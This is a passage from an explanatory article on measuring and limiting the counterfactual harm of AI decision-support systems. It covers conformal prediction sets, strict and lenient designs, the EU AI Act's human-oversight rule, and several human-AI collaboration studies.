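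| Accuracy alone | Least noise | Medium noise | Most noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.0% | 86.0% | 77.1% |
| VGG19 | 89.1% | 88.0% | 84.6% |
| DenseNet161 | 89.2% | 86.8% | 83.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.2% | 77.5% | 72.2% |
| ResNet152 | 80.4% | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| AlexNet | 78.4% | 74.5% | 69.1% |

For each noise level and classifier, the researchers chose the accepted range using a random 10% of the images, then measured harm and accuracy on the other 90%. They tested harm limits of 1% and 5% and repeated each experiment 50 times with different random splits.

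Nobody in this dataset had used a list, so the researchers had to simulate how accurate people would be with one. They split the images into an easier and a harder half and worked out how often people gave each answer for each true category. They then used these rates in a multinomial logit model, a standard model of how people choose among options, to predict what people would choose from shorter lists. In this model, removing one option makes all the others more likely, so shortening a list always makes people more likely to choose the true answer if it is still on the list.

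The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with real answers from the 2,751-person study by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, which covers only the noisiest images and the VGG19 classifier. The simulated accuracies differed somewhat from the observed ones, but as the threshold changed, both followed the same trend.

Every threshold below 1 caused some harm, with every classifier and at every noise level. The accepted ranges usually contained only thresholds within the harm limit, but often left out others that were also within it. The researchers attribute these omissions to estimation error, and larger calibration sets reduced them. At the 1% limit, the thresholds added by larger sets were also the most accurate, so collecting more unaided answers for calibration can recover some of the lost accuracy.

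A calibration set of 120 images is small for a limit of 1%. With one answer per image, the test would allow no harmful omissions. The dataset has nearly seven answers per noisy image, but people tend to find the same images hard, so these answers carry less information than the same number of separate cases. A better algorithm probably could not make up for the small sample. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to improve any valid method of this kind, but the gain here would be small. If scores have no ties and the limit makes a difference, the average rate of harmful omissions at λ̂(α) is already within 1/(n + 1) of the limit.

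On the noisiest images, the most accurate systems exceeded the 1% harm limit, so staying within it would mean giving up some accuracy. This was similar for all five classifiers and for the observed answers. On the less noisy images, the trade-off was minimal, probably partly because people working alone were already right 86% to 90% of the time, which left fewer errors for short lists to correct. The results were also similar when the researchers built the lists with a different scoring rule, which scores answers below the top one mainly by their rank.

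In all these experiments, the researchers used Proposition 1 to calculate harm by counting harmful omissions among the test images. They did so even for the second dataset, where they used the answers people gave with lists only to measure accuracy. The experiments therefore test whether a threshold chosen on some images keeps harmful omissions within the limit on others, but not whether counterfactual monotonicity holds. If it doesn't, total harm may exceed the limit at some of the accepted thresholds. The evidence that harm occurs is stronger, because harmful omissions are a lower bound on total harm even if the assumption fails.

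## Do the results carry over to other AI that assists human decisions?

The systems in the previous sections have a strict design, which accepts only answers on the software's list. If the list omits the true answer, the obvious remedy is a lenient design, which lets people overrule the list. A radiologist who is sure of a diagnosis that the software left out could then enter it anyway.

### Strict and lenient lists

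Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tried both designs in their study of noisy images. In the lenient design, participants were encouraged to choose from the list but could select "Other" to give an answer that wasn't on it. People were more accurate with the strict design at every competitive setting. The version of conformal prediction in this study could produce empty lists, and both designs then let people choose from all sixteen categories. At settings that produced many empty lists, people's accuracy with either design therefore approached that of people working alone.

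To explain the result, the researchers looked at the answers people gave with lenient lists, which they could overrule. People chose a correct answer that the list omitted less often than they missed one that it included. The comparison should count only the extra misses that come from being free to overrule the list, because people using strict lists also miss some listed answers.

In the hundred-case example, people using a strict list get 85 cases right. They miss 8 of the 93 true answers that are listed and all 7 that are not. Suppose that with a lenient list they recover 2 of those 7. If they miss 12 of the 93, they get 83 right, and the strict design is more accurate. If they miss only 9, they get 86 right, and the lenient design is more accurate, even though they still miss more listed answers than they recover unlisted ones. The measured accuracies are better evidence. People did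 better with strict lists on the same images, so the extra misses with lenient lists must have outnumbered the recoveries.

A more accurate design can still do more harm. Take the lenient list that leads to 83 right answers, and suppose that the person would have given both recovered answers when working alone and that the list misleads nobody when it contains the true answer. It then harms in 2 cases and helps in 8, while the strict list harms in 4 and helps in 12. The lenient list is two points less accurate but harms half as often, so a hospital that cares most about avoiding harm might prefer it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compared only the average accuracy of the two designs, so their results don't show which one did less harm.

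### When people can ignore the software

For a strict list, the rate of harmful omissions is a lower bound on the harm, and Proposition 1 equates the two. For a lenient list, neither the bound nor the equality holds. Someone who knows the omitted answer may choose it anyway, so an omission doesn't necessarily cause a mistake. Someone may also abandon a right answer after seeing the list, even when the list contains that answer. For the hundred cases, the records of unaided decisions are then consistent with any harm from 0 to 77%.

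The calculation would be useful again if a lenient list never misled a person who would have been right alone, as long as the list contained the true answer. All the harm would then come from omissions, and since some people will choose the true answer even when the list omits it, the 4% from Proposition 1 would become a maximum. A threshold that keeps harmful omissions below the limit α would also keep the harm below α, though it might make the lists longer than necessary. Nobody can verify this assumption either, and it may be harder to believe than the strict version, because a lenient list leaves every wrong answer available.

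Ordinary AI advice, in which the software suggests one answer and the person can ignore it, works like a lenient list with a single entry. If correct suggestions never mislead anyone, the harm is at most the share of cases in which the person would be right without help and the suggestion is wrong. A designer could reduce this share by showing a suggestion only when its score exceeds a cutoff. Raising the cutoff only removes suggestions, so the designer could use conformal risk control to choose it from old records, as with λ.

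This approach is much harder to apply to free-form advice from a chatbot. A reply might list the right diagnosis third but argue for the first, or recommend the right diagnosis for reasons a doctor can see are bad. There is then no clear test of whether the advice contains the true answer, so there is no simple loss to control.

### Should software limit what people can choose?

Gomez Rodriguez argues for the strict design because it performs better and gives the designer more control. With a strict list, the designer knows what an omission does and can set how often omissions happen. He and Straitouri argue that good results with a lenient list depend on people developing a sense of when to follow it, which is the difficulty that prediction sets were meant to avoid. They also point out that experts already work with systems that restrict them, such as automated ones that prevent a pilot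 from taking certain actions. Their conclusion covers only decision support systems that use prediction sets, for which they found that restricting people's choices improved accuracy.

The comparison with aircraft is only partly convincing. A system that stops a pilot from stalling blocks an action known to be dangerous, whereas a list blocks any answer that a classifier scores as unlikely, and that answer is sometimes correct. The image study also gave people little reason to overrule the software, because they and the classifier were looking at the same picture. A doctor who has talked to the patient may have information that the classifier lacks, and would lose more by having to choose from the list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for studies with experts such as doctors, and note that their own study cost £7,150 even without them.

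The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach to systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, its rule on human oversight, the people who oversee such a system must be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

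A strict list seems to conflict with the power to override, but the text requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it allows the organisation using the system to provide some of the safeguards itself. A hospital could let doctors switch the list off. If they had to do so before seeing it, they would be working unaided on that case, and the list could not harm the decision. If they could do so afterwards, the system would in effect be lenient, and limiting its harm would again require the extra assumption about lists that contain the true answer.

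The dispute is partly about whether people can tell when to trust software. The image study supports Gomez Rodriguez on this point for one task. But Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a gain in average accuracy does not show that a system has reduced them.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems in amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that other EU law regulates, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

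### Fighting a fire with fewer choices

Gomez Rodriguez's group has since extended the strict design from single answers to sequences of actions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play 16,000 rounds of a forest-fire game. The map has 100 tiles, and at each step the player puts out one burning tile while the others may set fire to their neighbours. An AI agent trained on the game scores every burning tile, and the system blocks those that score too far below the best one. The designer sets the cutoff, and the player's options range from every burning tile at the loosest setting to almost nothing but the agent's first choice at the strictest.

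At the best setting, players using the system scored 29.65% better than people playing without it and 2.31% better than the AI agent playing alone. The score counts tiles that catch fire as losses, so players with the system lost roughly 30% fewer tiles than those without it, and the agent alone would have lost about 28% fewer. The agent could therefore have achieved most of the improvement without a human player, although the additional gain from including one was statistically significant.

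The main results are averages and distributions of scores, and none of them measures counterfactual harm. The distribution of scores was better with the system than without it, but some players could still have done worse on a particular map than they would have alone. Proposition 1 can't be used to measure this harm, because no single move is the true answer and so there are no omissions to count. A definition of harm would have to compare whole games, with the same player on the same map and the same luck in how the fire spreads. A computer can reproduce the luck, but the player would remember the first game while playing the second.

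The method's range of settings includes full freedom for the player and, in effect, full control by the agent, so the best setting is guaranteed to do at least as well on average as either. Straitouri and colleagues say that high-stakes use would require extending the method to cover safety and fairness.

### Editing a list that the person wrote

The harm from a strict or lenient list is hard to measure because nobody records what the person would have answered alone on the same case. The system of Noorani and colleagues, in which the software edits a list that the person has already proposed, avoids this problem. With H for the person's list, C for the edited one and Y for the true answer, the designer sets two requirements:

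P(Y ∉ C, given that Y ∈ H) ≤ ε

P(Y ∈ C, given that Y ∉ H) ≥ 1 − δ

The software may only rarely remove the true answer when the person had listed it, which limits counterfactual harm. It must also add the true answer often enough when the person has missed it.

Noorani and colleagues prove that the shortest lists meeting both requirements use two cutoffs on the same score, one for keeping an answer the person proposed and another for adding one the person left out. Past cases where the person's list contained the true answer determine the cutoff for keeping, and the remaining cases determine the cutoff for adding.

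Suppose each person writes a single answer in the hundred cases, and the software removes 4 of the 77 that are right. The system would exceed a 5% limit on the measure of Noorani and colleagues (4 out of 77, or 5.2%) but meet a 5% limit on H(λ) (4 out of 100, or 4%). If people were right in only 40 of the 100 cases, a 5% limit on H(λ) would allow the software to remove up to 5 of the 40 right answers, or one in eight.

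Because both lists are recorded, anyone who later learns the true answer can check whether the software removed it, without assuming anything about how people choose. But this check detects only harm to the list, and a person still has to make a decision from it. That person may pick a wrong answer even when the final list contains the right one, and the software may have just added that wrong answer.

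The tests did not involve that last step or any live users. For noisy images, the researchers built each human list from the most common answers several people had given in an existing dataset. At the highest noise level, lists of two answers contained the true one 80% of the time. After editing, with ε at 5%, the lists contained it 90% of the time and averaged 1.49 answers. The classifier alone did as well with lists averaging 1.65 answers.

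A test on medical diagnosis used synthetic patients and took its "human" lists from a rule-based diagnostic program, whose first choice was right 71% of the time. Editing by GPT-5 raised this to 91% with 1.59 diagnoses per list, while the weaker GPT-4o needed 2.84 to reach 90%. These results show that the editing works on lists of this quality, but the test did not measure whether doctors would make better decisions with the edited lists.

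### Conversations with several rounds

People often exchange several messages with an AI system before they decide, and its earlier replies influence what they propose next. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to such exchanges. In each round, the person gives a list and a message, and the AI responds with its own list and message. The person decides when to stop.

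In a conversation, it is less clear what counts as the person having had the right answer, because they may have proposed it once and dropped it or defended it for several rounds. The user therefore chooses a rule for when the AI must include the true answer in its list. The rule could apply whenever the answer is on the person's current list, only after the person has listed it twice in a row, or from the moment they first propose it. Harm occurs if the AI's list omits the true answer in any round where the rule applies.

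An algorithm controls how often this happens by adjusting the cutoff τ for keeping answers after each problem, once the true answer is known:

τ (next problem) = max{0, τ + η(E − ε)}

Here E is 1 if harm occurred and 0 otherwise, ε is the harm limit, and η is the step size. With a limit of 5% and a step size of 0.1, each harmful conversation raises the cutoff by 0.095 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so the cutoff has no net change when one conversation in twenty is harmful. The scores never exceed 1, so once the cutoff reaches 1, the AI keeps every answer that the rule protects, and no harm can occur until the cutoff falls.

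So after T problems, the share with harm is at most ε + (1 + η)/(ηT), regardless of the people, the problems or the AI. For the same limit and step size, this bound is 6.1% after 1,000 problems. The share is now taken over all problems, as in H(λ), rather than only those in which the person had the right answer.

Noorani and colleagues first tested the method with one language model playing the doctor and another the assistant, then with 50 people recruited online. Participants saw 20 cluttered pictures for one second each. For every picture, they estimated the number of shapes of a certain kind, giving a range of three consecutive numbers. An AI assistant that had analysed a noisy version of the picture then showed its own list. Participants looked at the picture for another half second, revised their range, saw an updated list and gave a final answer. They could ignore the assistant throughout.

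Two of the study's three groups had a 5% harm limit but differed in how often the AI had to add a right number that the person had missed. In the group where the AI had to do this more often, participants whose first range contained the right number abandoned it 5.1% of the time when the AI's lists followed the rule and 35.3% when they broke it. The third group had the same requirement as this group but a 30% harm limit, and its participants gave up right answers more often. Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, this difference is good evidence that a looser limit leads people to give up more right answers.

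The jump from 5.1% to 35.3% is weaker evidence. The AI probably omitted the right number more often on confusing pictures, where people would also have been less sure of their first guess. The sample of omissions was also small. If the 1,000 trials were split evenly among the three groups, a 5% rate would mean only about 17 harmful conversations in the group behind these figures, and 6 reversals out of 17 would give 35.3%.

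Even so, the figures illustrate why Proposition 1 does not apply to advice that people can ignore. Suppose that the AI's lists omit the right number in 5 of 100 trials in which the first guess was right. If Proposition 1 applied, people would lose the right answer in those 5 trials and in no others. At the observed rates, they would lose it in about 2 of those 5 trials and in about 5 of the other 95. Some of the losses in the other 95 trials may have nothing to do with the AI, because people can change their minds just by looking at the picture again.

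### What trials of AI advice can show

In the shape-counting study, everyone answered before seeing the advice, so the study recorded which individuals changed their answers. Most trials of AI in medicine instead assign some doctors to work with the system and others to work without it. Such trials compare group averages, so they cannot identify the patients who would have done better without the system.

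Another limitation of these trials is that developers update their models faster than anyone can test them this way. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* uses data from a trial of an old model to bound the average outcome that a new one would produce. It assumes that correct predictions cause no harm and that people trust a model more if it performs better on cases like the one in front of them. Greater trust improves outcomes when the prediction is right and worsens them when it is wrong. If people do trust better models more, a more accurate model makes fewer errors but each one does more damage, so a developer cannot assume that people will resist a new model's mistakes as often as they resisted the old one's.

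Trial data can refute the first assumption. Researchers would compare patients' average outcomes under two tested models in the cases where one model was right and the other wrong. If patients did better on average with the wrong model, the assumption is false. Even if they did worse, it could still be false for some patients, just as evidence for interventional monotonicity does not establish counterfactual monotonicity.

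The method can also work without a trial, using records of decisions people made before they had any AI. In one simulation, partly built on data about judges' bail decisions, it placed the average outcome of a new alert system between 0.624 and 0.764 on a 0-to-1 scale, and the true value was 0.696. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez use old records in a similar way, but to estimate harm rather than an average outcome.

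A trial designed to measure harm could give some doctors deliberately wrong advice about archived cases and others no advice. If doctors were right 80% of the time without advice and 65% of the time with wrong advice, Kallus's formula implies that the wrong advice would have turned between 15% and 35% of all decisions from right to wrong.

Asking each doctor for a diagnosis before and after the advice would show when a doctor changed the diagnosis, as in the shape-counting study. But a doctor who has already given a diagnosis may be less willing to change it than one who sees the advice from the start, so this design could underestimate the harm in ordinary use. Researchers could check for this by also showing some doctors the advice from the start and comparing the two groups' final accuracy.
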